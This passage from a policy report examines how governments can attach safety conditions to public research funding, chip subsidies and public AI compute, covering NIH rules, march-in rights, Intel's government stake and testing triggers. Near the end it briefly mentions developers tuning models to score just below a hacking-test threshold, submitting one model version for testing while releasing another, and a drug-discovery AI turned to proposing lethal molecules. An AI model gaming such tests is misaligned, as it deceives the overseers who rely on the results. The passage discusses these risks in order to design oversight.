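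Organisations without federal funding have even fewer duties. The government "strongly" encourages them to adopt equivalent checks and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for a grant or contract. That warning might influence a start-up that hopes to win federal contracts, but not a company that will never need one. The government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation.

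Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, including a proposal for any new laws the strategy needed. In July 2026, the government still planned to have a working group explore the options.

The history of recombinant DNA is somewhat reassuring. NIH invites companies it doesn't fund to follow the NIH Guidelines voluntarily, and some early biotechnology companies did. Around 1980, for example, the drug company Eli Lilly asked NIH for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in larger volumes than the Guidelines then allowed. Lilly had good commercial reasons to cooperate, because Congress had recently considered compulsory rules, some cities had passed their own, and looking careless would have been risky for a company launching an unfamiliar kind of medicine.

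Eli Lilly's request is good evidence that a funder's standard can spread to companies it does not fund. It provides little information about how many companies complied, because a firm that ignored the Guidelines had no reason to tell NIH. Voluntary compliance is most likely when the rules impose little burden and companies expect legislation if they behave badly.

### Safety conditions for AI compute

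A compute funder could adapt the reporting term from EcoHealth's grant. The funder and developer might agree on tests of the model's hacking ability to run at intervals during training. If the model's score passed a set limit, the developer would have to pause and inform the government's testing body before using any more GPU-hours. Because the tests would take place during training rather than on the finished model, the funder would still have compute to withhold.

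The limit would be harder to define for a model than for a virus. A model's score on a hacking test can depend heavily on the tools it has and the number of attempts it gets, so the agreement would need to fix both. The funder should also require the raw results, given how long NIH and EcoHealth argued over whether two graphs came from the same experiment. A public supercomputer would make this easier because the developer could run the tests on it and the operator could keep the records.

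If a condition covered the whole institution, a company that accepted 50,000 public GPU-hours might have to protect and test all its models, including those it trained on its own chips. NIH's reasoning supports this fairly well for security, since all the company's models may rely on the same staff, passwords and storage. The reasoning is less convincing for testing, because one team's untested model does not make another team's model more dangerous. A broad duty would also lead more companies to refuse the compute, especially frontier developers with private funding.

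Universities are a better fit because they already have biosafety committees. A compute funder could also limit the duty by following NIH, which extends its rules only to the kind of research it funds. For example, the duty might cover every large model that a university trains on data about viruses, but not its translation software.

Such a condition would fill a gap in the 2026 policy, which does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. For now, a university team could probably use a NAIRR machine to train a model to design more contagious viruses without breaking the federal ban, as long as nobody planned to make the viruses.

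## Patent rights and chip subsidies in the United States

The US government keeps some powers over organisations it has already paid. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a federal agency can make the owner of a patent on a publicly funded invention license it to a competitor. As of February 2026, no agency had used this power. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, the Commerce Department can demand its money back from a company that breaks certain terms. In 2025 the department gave up many of its rights over Intel, the largest recipient of chip subsidies, and took shares in the company instead.

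### Who owns a federally funded invention

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university or company that invents something with federal research money may keep the patent and either develop the invention itself or license it to somebody else. Congress allowed this so that inventions would reach the market. The Act covers any invention that a recipient conceives, or first makes work, during the funded research.

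In return, the recipient must tell the funding agency about the invention on time and state in the patent that federal money supported the work. If the recipient gives one company the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States, that company must normally agree to make the product substantially there. The government also keeps a permanent free licence to use the invention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*.

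The agency that paid for the research has one further power, known as march-in rights. It can require the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license the invention to another suitable applicant on reasonable terms. If they refuse, the agency can grant the licence itself. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists four grounds:

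- The owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner or licensee is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- They are not meeting federal requirements for public use.
- They have broken or never made the required promise to manufacture in the United States.

For example, a university might license a water filter to a company that shelves it to protect an older product. The agency that funded the research could order a licence for a rival that wanted to sell the filter. The agency would first have to prove that its grant led to the invention, which can be difficult because some patents omit the federal funding or list the wrong grant.

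### Xtandi and the price of drugs

Federal agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in, the first in 1997, and have declined them all. Most petitioners wanted cheaper medicines. They argued that a drug patients cannot afford does not meet the Act's definition of practical application, which requires an invention's benefits to be available to the public "on reasonable terms".

The best-known case is Xtandi, a prostate cancer treatment that could cost an uninsured American up to $178,000 a year. One person GAO interviewed put the price in other rich countries at $30,000 to $57,000. Three of the drug's patents came from University of California research funded by federal grants. Patients and campaigners petitioned the government several times between 2016 and 2021.

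NIH (2023) rejected the last of these petitions on 21 March 2023, 16 months after it arrived, because Xtandi was already widely available. It also doubted that marching in would lower the price, given the length of the procedure and the time left on the patents. The first of the three patents was due to expire in May 2026, more than three years later, and the last in August 2027. A critic writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2023) pointed out that the government had by then rejected three petitions on the same drug over seven years. Long delays use up the time left on the patents, which can make marching in less likely to lower the price.

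The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2023), an advocacy group that defends the Act, welcomed the refusal, arguing that Congress never meant march-in rights to control the price of a product that had successfully reached the market. In January 2021, the Trump administration proposed barring agencies from marching in on the basis of price alone. The Biden administration dropped that proposal and in December 2023 published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price as one factor.

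Of the 51,762 comments for or against the draft, 91 per cent supported it. About 98 per cent of all comments followed one of nine templates, so the level of support mainly reflects how well campaigners had organised. All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft. By December 2025 officials had no date for finishing the draft because the agencies could not agree.

The government could not use march-in rights on most medicines, even if it wanted to. An academic study cited by GAO found that only 18 of 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 had federal funding acknowledged in all their patents. A generic manufacturer that gets a licence to one patent still cannot sell the drug if the drug's owner also holds a privately funded patent on it.

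### The review of Harvard's patents

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard University that the government planned to march in on its patents. He accused Harvard of failing "to live up to its obligations to the American taxpayer" and announced an immediate review of its federally funded research, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). *March-In Rights Revisited*, by the law firm Quarles, lists the alleged breaches as late disclosure of inventions, failure to favour American industry and failure to put inventions to practical use.

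Lutnick threatened both to license Harvard's patents and to take ownership of them, according to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*. These are separate powers. Disclosing an invention late could harm Harvard more than failing to develop it, because the government can claim ownership of an invention that was not disclosed on time, whereas its march-in rights lead only to a licence.

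Lutnick's Commerce Department also could not march in alone on a patent that came from an NIH grant, because only the agency that funded an invention can do so. Six months after his letter, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised the right.

The threat differed from earlier cases because the government acted without a petition and targeted a whole university rather than one product. The Bayh-Dole Coalition responded that the government should base its oversight on the law's requirements and apply it evenly. The law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), thinks that recent announcements suggest the government is willing to use march-in rights as leverage over organisations with federal funding. No court decisions or past uses define the limits of the power, so a university has little basis for judging how serious such a threat is.

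### Whether an unused right changes behaviour

Nacht (2024), a patent lawyer, argues that the threat of march-in is "essentially non-existent" because the government had never carried it out in 44 years. The record supports her, at least on drug prices, since petitioners have always lost and any company deciding what to charge can see that. The FDA's fines for late clinical-trial results were a similarly weak threat because they went unused.

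Several people told GAO that march-in rights are valuable because they give the government leverage to get inventions developed. Officials at NIH, NASA and the Defense Department said much the same in 2009. These officials deal with patent owners and may see pressure on them that never becomes public. But they also have an incentive to consider their own powers useful, and GAO does not describe any company that changed its plans because the government might march in.

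University licences offer some indirect evidence. They typically set deadlines for research and for bringing a product to market, and the university can end the licence if the company misses them. One university official said the university rarely had to remind companies of these deadlines. Such terms make a march-in less likely, since an invention that one company abandons can go to another. However, a university that earns royalties would want the same terms for a privately funded invention. Comparing its licences for publicly and privately funded inventions would provide much better evidence.

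Opponents of the 2023 draft also took the right seriously. Universities warned that if agencies could march in over price, companies would avoid university patents and investors would avoid start-ups that depended on them. This suggests that the right could influence licensing if people expected the government to use it. The warnings are weaker evidence about the effect of the existing right, because the universities were objecting to a wider one. Opposing a regulation also takes little effort, so the universities might have objected even if they doubted that it would ever matter.

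Both sides may be right about different kinds of conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH has repeatedly explained that a high price alone does not justify marching in while patients can get the drug. Those explanations removed most of the threat that NIH would march in over high prices. NIH has given companies no such assurance about leaving a useful invention unused, so the right may still discourage that, although there is little evidence that it does.

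March-in rights would be a poor model for a safety condition on AI, even if agencies used them freely. The health-and-safety ground lets the government increase the supply of something the public needs, but not withdraw a dangerous product, and licensing a dangerous model to a second company would increase the risk. Developers also tend to protect a model's parameters through secrecy rather than patents. The government's permanent licence is a more useful idea, because a similar term in a compute agreement could let officials run a finished model for testing. The agreement would also have to require the developer to provide access, since a licence alone would not give officials the secret parameters needed to run the model.

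### Conditions on the chip subsidies

The CHIPS Act provided about $52 billion in grants and loan guarantees, according to the 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.865 billion for factories. Secure Enclave, a separate programme that pays for national security chips, was worth up to about $3.2 billion more.

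Intel received its factory subsidy in stages as it reached milestones such as finishing construction or meeting a production target, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. By early 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion, so the Commerce Department still controlled nearly three quarters of the award and could withhold the rest if Intel fell behind.

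Intel also promised to pay the government a share of each project's free cash flow (roughly the cash left after running costs and investment) above an agreed threshold. Taxpayers would therefore recover part of the subsidy if a factory did very well, but Intel would not have to share the cash flow from one that did only moderately well.

Other conditions applied beyond the subsidised factories. Intel accepted limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, most importantly China, and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. Without such limits, a company could use public money to build an American factory and spend what it saved on a Chinese one. The limits remain useful to the government after the last payment, when it has no more milestones to enforce and depends on clawback.

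### How the government exchanged conditions for shares

President Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025, and his administration held back the rest of Intel's funding under the act while it sought new terms. On 7 August he demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. They met at the White House four days later, and Trump dropped the demand. He later said he had told Tan that the country should receive 10 per cent of Intel.

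Lutnick had a simpler justification. "We should get an equity stake for our money," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has since sued Tan and Lutnick over the deal, and his lawsuit has made internal documents public. According to company notes described in Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel on 18 August against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences. Two days later the directors favoured renegotiating some terms, but soon accepted the deal.

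Intel's lawyers reply that there was some negotiation and that the agreement made the remaining grants available immediately, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. Intel and the Commerce Department both say the deal was legal.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, sets out the exchange of subsidies for shares. The government would pay the remaining $5.695 billion of factory funding and continue the Secure Enclave payments. Intel would issue about 275 million shares for the factory funding and set aside another 159 million to hand over as the Secure Enclave payments arrived. The average price was about $20.47 a share, below the market price.

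Intel gave the government shares to receive $8.9 billion sooner and with fewer conditions. The government had already promised the money, but Intel had not yet earned all of it under the original milestones. Intel's description of the deal as an $8.9 billion investment is therefore not quite right, and neither is Trump's boast that the government had paid nothing.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the terms that changed and those that survived.

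| Condition on the factory award | After the deal |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Removed, after Intel certified at least $7.865 billion of eligible spending |
| Share free cash flow above a threshold | Removed |
| Follow agreed workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Limit expansion of chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
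| Spend the award only in the United States, and not on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Not sell control of the company to prohibited buyers | Kept |
| Repay some or all of the award after a breach | Kept for the remaining duties |

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained to Lutnick that Intel had received billions with "no meaningful strings attached". The complaint overlooks the substantial foreign limits. It is fairer about the factories, because the government had paid for construction and production but gave up the terms that tied its money to either.

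### What the shares can and cannot do

The government's Intel shares have been a good investment so far. The full holding was worth $27.1 billion at the closing price on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, though that was less than half its value in June. But the government gains from a higher share price even if Intel achieves it by delaying a factory or cutting staff.

The government also got little formal control over Intel. It took no seat on the board, and it must vote as the board recommends except on a few matters, such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. South Korea would have to negotiate stronger rights than these for its planned stake in a frontier AI company to give it much leverage.

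The government wants Intel to keep its foundry business, which makes chips, and one term puts direct pressure on Intel to do so. The government received a warrant to buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51 per cent. At December's price of $62.54, the warrant would be worth about $10 billion to the government if Intel gave up control, largely at the expense of other shareholders.

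The warrant is much easier to use than a march-in right. The government would not have to prove a health need or shut anything down, and it would make money by exercising the warrant. But the warrant is worth exercising only while Intel's shares trade above $20. If the company were failing and its shares had collapsed, it would be more likely to sell the foundry business and would have less to fear from the warrant. The warrant also expires in August 2030.

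The government may have more informal influence over Intel than the agreement gives it. Tan telephoned Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and Lutnick approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). Any large shareholder might expect such a call, but Intel had warned investors that the government also has extensive powers over the laws and regulations that affect the company, and few executives would want to surprise it.

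### Recipients that the government needs

In 2025, Intel was short of cash, and the government was holding money that the company had expected to receive. This put officials in a strong position to demand shares in Intel.

The government would have had more trouble enforcing the original conditions. Suppose Intel had missed a construction milestone because it was running out of money. Withholding the next payment would have delayed the factory further, and demanding back the $2.2 billion Intel had already received would have been worse. "Intel needs a lot of help, and the U.S. needs Intel," Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the think tank RAND, said in the Hindustan Times article *Inside Intel’s Tricky Dance With Trump*. The article also reports that Trump would probably have to find other ways to support Intel because he did not want it to fail during his presidency.

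In an earlier example, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors when the carmaker was close to bankruptcy, took a stake of roughly 60 per cent and eventually lost about $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025). A government prepared to lose that much to save a company is unlikely to punish it for breaking a condition if the penalty would ruin it.

The government can credibly threaten to delay most research grants. A university laboratory may depend heavily on NIH, but NIH can delay its money without endangering American medicine, because many other laboratories do similar work. Intel, by contrast, was one of very few American companies that could make advanced chips, so the government had almost no one to replace it with.

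The same difference could arise among AI developers. South Korea was able to remove Naver from its model-building contest because other teams were ready to continue. If the government puts its much larger planned investment into a single frontier developer, it will have much more at stake in that developer's success and may hesitate to stop the project over a failed safety test. Supporting a second developer would be expensive, but it would give the government a realistic alternative if the first refused to comply.

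## How much bargaining power public compute gives a government

In 2025 Intel needed its remaining subsidy badly enough to give up shares for it. A developer that applies for public compute makes a similar calculation. It compares what it could do with the government's compute with what it could do without it, and accepts the conditions if the difference is worth more than they cost:

value of the public compute − value of the outside option > cost of the conditions

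Suppose a start-up needs 150,000 GPU-hours for a project worth $2 million to it. If it could rent those hours for about $400,000, free public compute would save it that amount, so it should accept any conditions that cost it less than $400,000. If it cannot raise the money, or every cloud provider has sold out, it can't do the project without public compute, so it should accept conditions costing up to $2 million. The government offers the same GPU-hours in both cases but has five times as much bargaining power in the second.

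The burden of a condition also depends on who has to meet it. Waiting four weeks for a test does a university team very little harm, unless a rival is about to publish the same result, but the delay could make a start-up miss its next round of funding. Publishing a trained model may help an academic's career but destroy a company's main asset. Vague conditions are a burden for everyone because a cautious developer has to allow for the strictest reading.

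### The value of an allocation

An H100-class chip performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour at 40 per cent utilisation. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put H100 rental at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table uses the lowest and highest of these prices.

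| Compute | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² | $55,000 to $90,000 |
| Largest award to a UK start-up | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | $2.7 million to $4.5 million |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 12 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $32 million to $53 million |
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | 10²⁶ | $190 million to $310 million |
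| xAI's Colossus (as of March 2025) for 90 days | 430 million | 6 × 10²⁶ | $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion |

The bottom rows probably overstate what a large developer pays, since it owns its chips or rents them in bulk, but the differences in scale are still clear. If the UK gave one company all of Isambard-AI for three months and stopped all other work on it, the company would have about a sixth of the compute needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

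An award of a million GPU-hours is worth several million dollars, which is substantial for a small company but negligible for a frontier developer. Anthropic's annualized revenue was over $25 billion in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that rate, the company took in the rental value of a million GPU-hours in less than two hours. A testing condition that delayed a major release by even a day could easily cost it more than the compute was worth.

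### Public and private capacity

Governments used to own the most powerful machines. In 2019, the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had about 28,000 chips and cost around $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which draws on data from about 500 machines. Over the same period, the public share of total performance fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. Machines with mixed ownership or funding made up the rest.

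The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines better than private ones, because companies disclose less, so the private share may be higher than the dataset shows.

The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, the largest known private one. The performance of the best company machines was growing 2.7-fold a year, and that of the best public machines 1.9-fold. If both trends had continued, the largest public machine would have had about 12 per cent of the largest private machine's performance by the end of 2026.

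El Capitan has 22 per cent of Colossus's performance, but at 40 per cent utilisation it could in theory complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company machines had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs, not counting the experiments that come first. By that measure, in early 2025 the US government already owned a machine big enough to train a frontier model. To bargain with it, though, the government would have to give one company nearly all of it for months and turn away the scientists it was built for.

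El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus. Governments can therefore get good value when they buy hardware, partly because they often receive larger discounts. But they spend far less in total. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that Elon Musk said in 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. That is more than three times the roughly €10 billion that the EU and its member states would spend on computing time at all seven planned gigafactories if the states matched the EU's maximum contribution.

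### What the public share of a gigafactory buys

The EU and participating countries can together commit 34 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, but they will probably get much less than 34 per cent of the computing time.

For a large gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips and computing infrastructure that cost €5.9 billion, the public commitment would be about €2 billion. If every chip ran continuously for five years, the facility would supply about 4.4 billion GPU-hours. The public bodies would receive 34 per cent of those hours only if the consortium charged about €1.35 an hour, which would cover only the cost of the computing infrastructure. But the price also has to cover electricity, staff, buildings, interest, profit and unsold hours. At a hypothetical price of €2.50 an hour, €2 billion would buy 800 million GPU-hours, or about 18 per cent of the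 total. Developers would get fewer hours than that, because some of the money will go on ready-to-use AI services.

Eighteen per cent would still equal about three quarters of the capacity of JUPITER, the German supercomputer. That is 160 million GPU-hours a year, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If governments reserved that time for one or two developers, even a fairly large AI company might want it. If they divided it equally among 500 start-ups, each would receive 320,000 GPU-hours a year, too little to matter to a frontier developer. The second approach is more likely, since supporting smaller companies is one of the main purposes of gigafactories.

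### Who needs public compute most

Academic researchers depend on public compute more than anyone else, and a laboratory with no other way to do its research will accept a lot of paperwork to get it. Nagar and Eaves (2025) write in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that universities cannot afford to buy large clusters or rent large numbers of GPUs. They estimate that the NAIRR pilot's capacity equals only about 5,000 H100s, which they consider too little for the entire US research community. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that academic institutions produced about 65 per cent of large machine-learning models in 2012 but only 10 per cent in 2023.

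Some programmes deliberately choose applicants who have few other ways to get compute. In its 2025 call for researchers, the UK Government asked applicants for evidence that a shortage of compute, rather than expertise, was holding back their organisation. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. It also gives the government more leverage over the applicants it selects, because a company rich enough to reject the conditions would struggle to meet this criterion.

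Start-ups are the next most dependent group, but their dependence varies by country and over time. British start-ups have asked Sovereign AI for far more GPU-hours than it can give them. In the United States, Nagar and Eaves think early-stage companies may be able to rely on private finance instead. A condition that a British start-up would accept might therefore drive away a similar American start-up. A start-up that raises $100 million halfway through its compute award may also stop caring whether it gets another award.

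Companies building national models are even less dependent on public compute, although the degree varies widely. The chips that South Korea offered Motif for one six-month stage were worth about $18 million to $30 million at the H100 prices above, which few start-ups could easily replace. SK Telecom was in a much stronger bargaining position because it already had its own cluster.

Frontier developers need public compute least, so a government that offers them only GPU-hours has very little bargaining power. They might accept conditions in return for something scarcer, such as a site with electricity.

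### The case for bargaining with compute

People who want more public investment in AI often see conditions as a fair exchange. Davies and Vipra argue that public compute, as a large investment of taxpayers' money, should produce clear public benefits. They suggest that facilities could require users to share trained models while still letting them build commercial products. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a position paper on publicly supported AI, goes further, proposing that governments encourage or require private companies to make commitments on openness, safety and community control. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends giving priority to public-interest projects, with published eligibility criteria, independent review and contractual safeguards.

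*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the organisations with the most compute also set the agenda for what people build and evaluate. A government can change this to some extent by choosing whom to support. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risks so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. For example, a government could give large allocations to teams building AI systems that find and repair security flaws. It needs no bargaining power over those teams because they already want to do the work.

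The same paper calls allocation a "blunt tool" because it relies on knowing in advance which projects will be beneficial. Most developers do a mixture of useful, harmless and possibly harmful work, and a promising project can turn out badly. Careful selection still helps, but this is a good reason to attach conditions as well, such as a duty to report unexpected results so that the funder has a chance to respond.

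The paper also warns that subsidised compute without proper oversight carries the same risks as any other AI development, and that poorly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. This argument does not depend on leverage over the wider industry, because a government that pays for a model has some responsibility for what that model can do, even if it has no control over more powerful ones. For small programmes such as AIRR and NAIRR, this seems a much better justification for safety conditions than the hope of influencing frontier developers.

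*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them, proposes that the leading developers accept evaluations and oversight in return for privileged access to government resources. It suggests that these resources could include government-led cyber and physical security, which might need access to information about the company's systems to work properly. Offering security is more promising than offering GPU-hours, because a company that fears theft by a foreign intelligence service cannot buy the same protection elsewhere, however many chips it owns.

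### The objections

Strict conditions may drive developers away. Davies and Vipra support conditions but warn that overly restrictive ones could deter valuable research. According to Nagar and Eaves, for example, EuroHPC's research programme lets companies use its supercomputers for free if they commit to publishing the results. A company whose business depends on keeping its model secret would probably prefer to rent computing power instead.

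Applicants who leave over the conditions are likely to be those with the best outside options, including the companies that investors consider most promising. Their loss may not matter if others can use the compute equally well. A long waiting list can hide the loss, because the machine will be full either way. To detect it, a funder could ask applicants why they withdrew. It could also offer both free compute with a duty to publish and paid compute without one, and see how many companies choose to pay.

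A more serious problem is that the conditions would burden the least dangerous developers. If general-purpose models become more dangerous with more training compute, a testing duty on public compute would mostly cover small, low-risk models and miss the most capable ones.

This objection is persuasive for ordinary chatbots but less so for specialised models. A fairly small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that the cost of reaching any given level of capability will keep falling, so an allocation that is harmless today may be enough to train a worrying model in a few years. A funder could address both problems by applying its strictest conditions only to training runs that involve sensitive subjects or are unusually large, and reviewing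 these limits every year.

Regulation could avoid relying on this bargaining power by applying to large developers whether or not they use public compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out four kinds of requirement for such developers. They would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, provide information about their security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. These rules would not affect a student training a small model. The paper identifies 10²⁶ FLOP as a common threshold for extra scrutiny.

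For frontier models, regulation is a better tool than conditions on public compute where a government can pass it, because the largest developers can avoid the conditions by declining the compute. Conditions are still useful for duties that would be unreasonable to impose on everybody, such as publishing a model that taxpayers helped fund. They also let officials try out a requirement on a few dozen recipients before writing it into law.

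*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of using compute for broad domestic regulation and argues that limiting or denying compute to the domestic economy is senseless. But it supports faster federal permits for data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements, which it calls "eminently achievable". Even a sceptic can therefore accept a narrow bargain, at least if the government offers something companies really want and the condition applies to the same facility.

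### What would strengthen the government's position

A chip shortage makes public compute more valuable even if the government does nothing. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. An award of a million GPU-hours therefore became worth $650,000 more in five months. On-demand capacity had also sold out. A start-up that cannot find chips at any price needs the government's chips more than the rental price suggests. Prices for the H100 and the newer H200 were still rising in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

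The rise in rental prices strengthens a government's bargaining position only if it already owns chips or has fixed the price in advance, because the same rise cut the number of hours that a fixed cloud credit could buy by more than a quarter. Frontier developers are also fairly well protected, since they own or have already contracted for much of the compute they need, so a shortage mainly increases leverage over start-ups. That leverage may not last. Before this rise, the market had expected rental prices to fall steadily, and a funder that adopted demanding conditions during the shortage might find that its applicants went back to renting once the shortage ended.

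Electricity may become a tighter limit than chips. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect power to be the main constraint on growth. This would make federal land and grid connections better bargaining tools than computing time. But developers can respond by splitting a training run between several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. Each site then needs less power, so developers have more landlords to choose from.

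Building larger public machines would help, but keeping up would be very expensive for a government. Pilz and colleagues extend past trends to estimate that the leading machine's hardware would cost $14 billion in 2026 and $200 billion in 2030. Paying for a single large run is more realistic. At recent rental prices, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $190 million to $310 million, which a rich country could afford. However, the compute used in the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so an offer that attracts a leading developer one year may seem small the next.

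Several governments could share the cost of public compute, as they do through EuroHPC. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* also includes plans for partnerships with "like-minded countries", although it presents them as a way to widen researchers' access. Pooling compute would help governments impose conditions if they agreed on common terms, but each would have to give up some control over who received compute and what recipients promised in return.

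The most ambitious version is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would jointly build and run a very large computing facility. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes how members could start small and invest more as trust grew, and how the project could pause if a member raised a serious safety concern. The governments would own the facility and could train models there themselves, so they would not have to persuade a private developer to accept their terms. But nobody has agreed how to govern such a project, and the paper warns that concentrating AI in one organisation could help an oppressive government monopolise it.

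The same paper discusses a more drastic way to change companies' outside options. Governments could buy most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices, hold them in a reserve, and then sell or lease them to developers. A company that refused the conditions would have nowhere else to get new chips, though it could keep using its old ones. The paper lists serious drawbacks, including the enormous initial cost, higher chip prices and the power this would give a few officials. Under this plan, the conditions would apply to nearly every large developer, as a regulation does, but officials could enforce them simply by refusing to supply chips.

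## Making access depend on government safety testing

Before the British or American programme opened, researchers proposed tying public compute to safety review. In June 2022, while a task force was still designing NAIRR, Heim and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, recommended stricter review for larger allocations (*Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2022). They chose compute as the measure because models generally perform better when trained with more of it, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the quality of training data. They wanted reviewers to examine powerful systems before they were built and again before they were published.

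Two months later they made the same recommendation to the UK government in *Future of Compute Review* (2022). The official review that followed gave the risks of AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations, according to *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023). They proposed that developers who receive large amounts of AIRR time should have to "demonstrate responsible use or subject systems to external review or scrutiny". This is fairly mild, because a developer could choose the first option and never show anyone its model, or choose external review and hire a private auditor.

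None of these proposals requires a government body to test the finished model. Executive Order 14141 named a government tester, but it offered land rather than compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that official approvals could depend on testing highly capable models "to a specified standard", but it is about commercial cloud companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends exploring conditions on access to public compute, but its purpose is to stop private companies from capturing the value of that compute, not to make models safer. A government that wanted a testing condition would therefore have to work out most of the details itself.

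### Which projects to test

The simplest trigger for testing is a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls such thresholds the most effective "initial filter" for finding risky models, though it would let government safety institutes add other measures. A funder knows how much compute it is allocating before training begins, when the model's capabilities are still unknown.

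The funder could catch some small but dangerous models, such as those trained on virus data, by using the field of work as a second trigger. Heim and Anderljung suggest stricter rules for high-risk fields, but they point out that developers can easily put a model to a different use. In one experiment they describe, scientists took an AI system designed to discover medicines and had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It proposed several that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. An application form for that system would have mentioned only medicine, so the second trigger could have missed it.

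A capability trigger avoids relying on the applicant's description. It would use short tests during training, similar to the reporting term in EcoHealth's grant, and a high score would lead to a full evaluation. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability trigger. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Keeping the test secret may stop developers from training their models to score just below the limit. But a start-up deciding whether to apply for compute needs to know what would trigger a test, so a public programme should publish at least the general rule.

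The three triggers work best together. The government can use a project's size and field to choose which developers run the short tests, then use the scores to choose which models to examine thoroughly.

### What the testers would need

The condition has to specify which version of the model the developer must hand over. Otherwise a developer could submit one version and release another, so the agreement should require a digital fingerprint of the parameters that anyone can compare with the released file. The agreement also needs a rule for when later versions must be retested. Retesting after every minor update would be excessive, but the original results may no longer apply if the developer doubles the amount of training or gives the model new tools.

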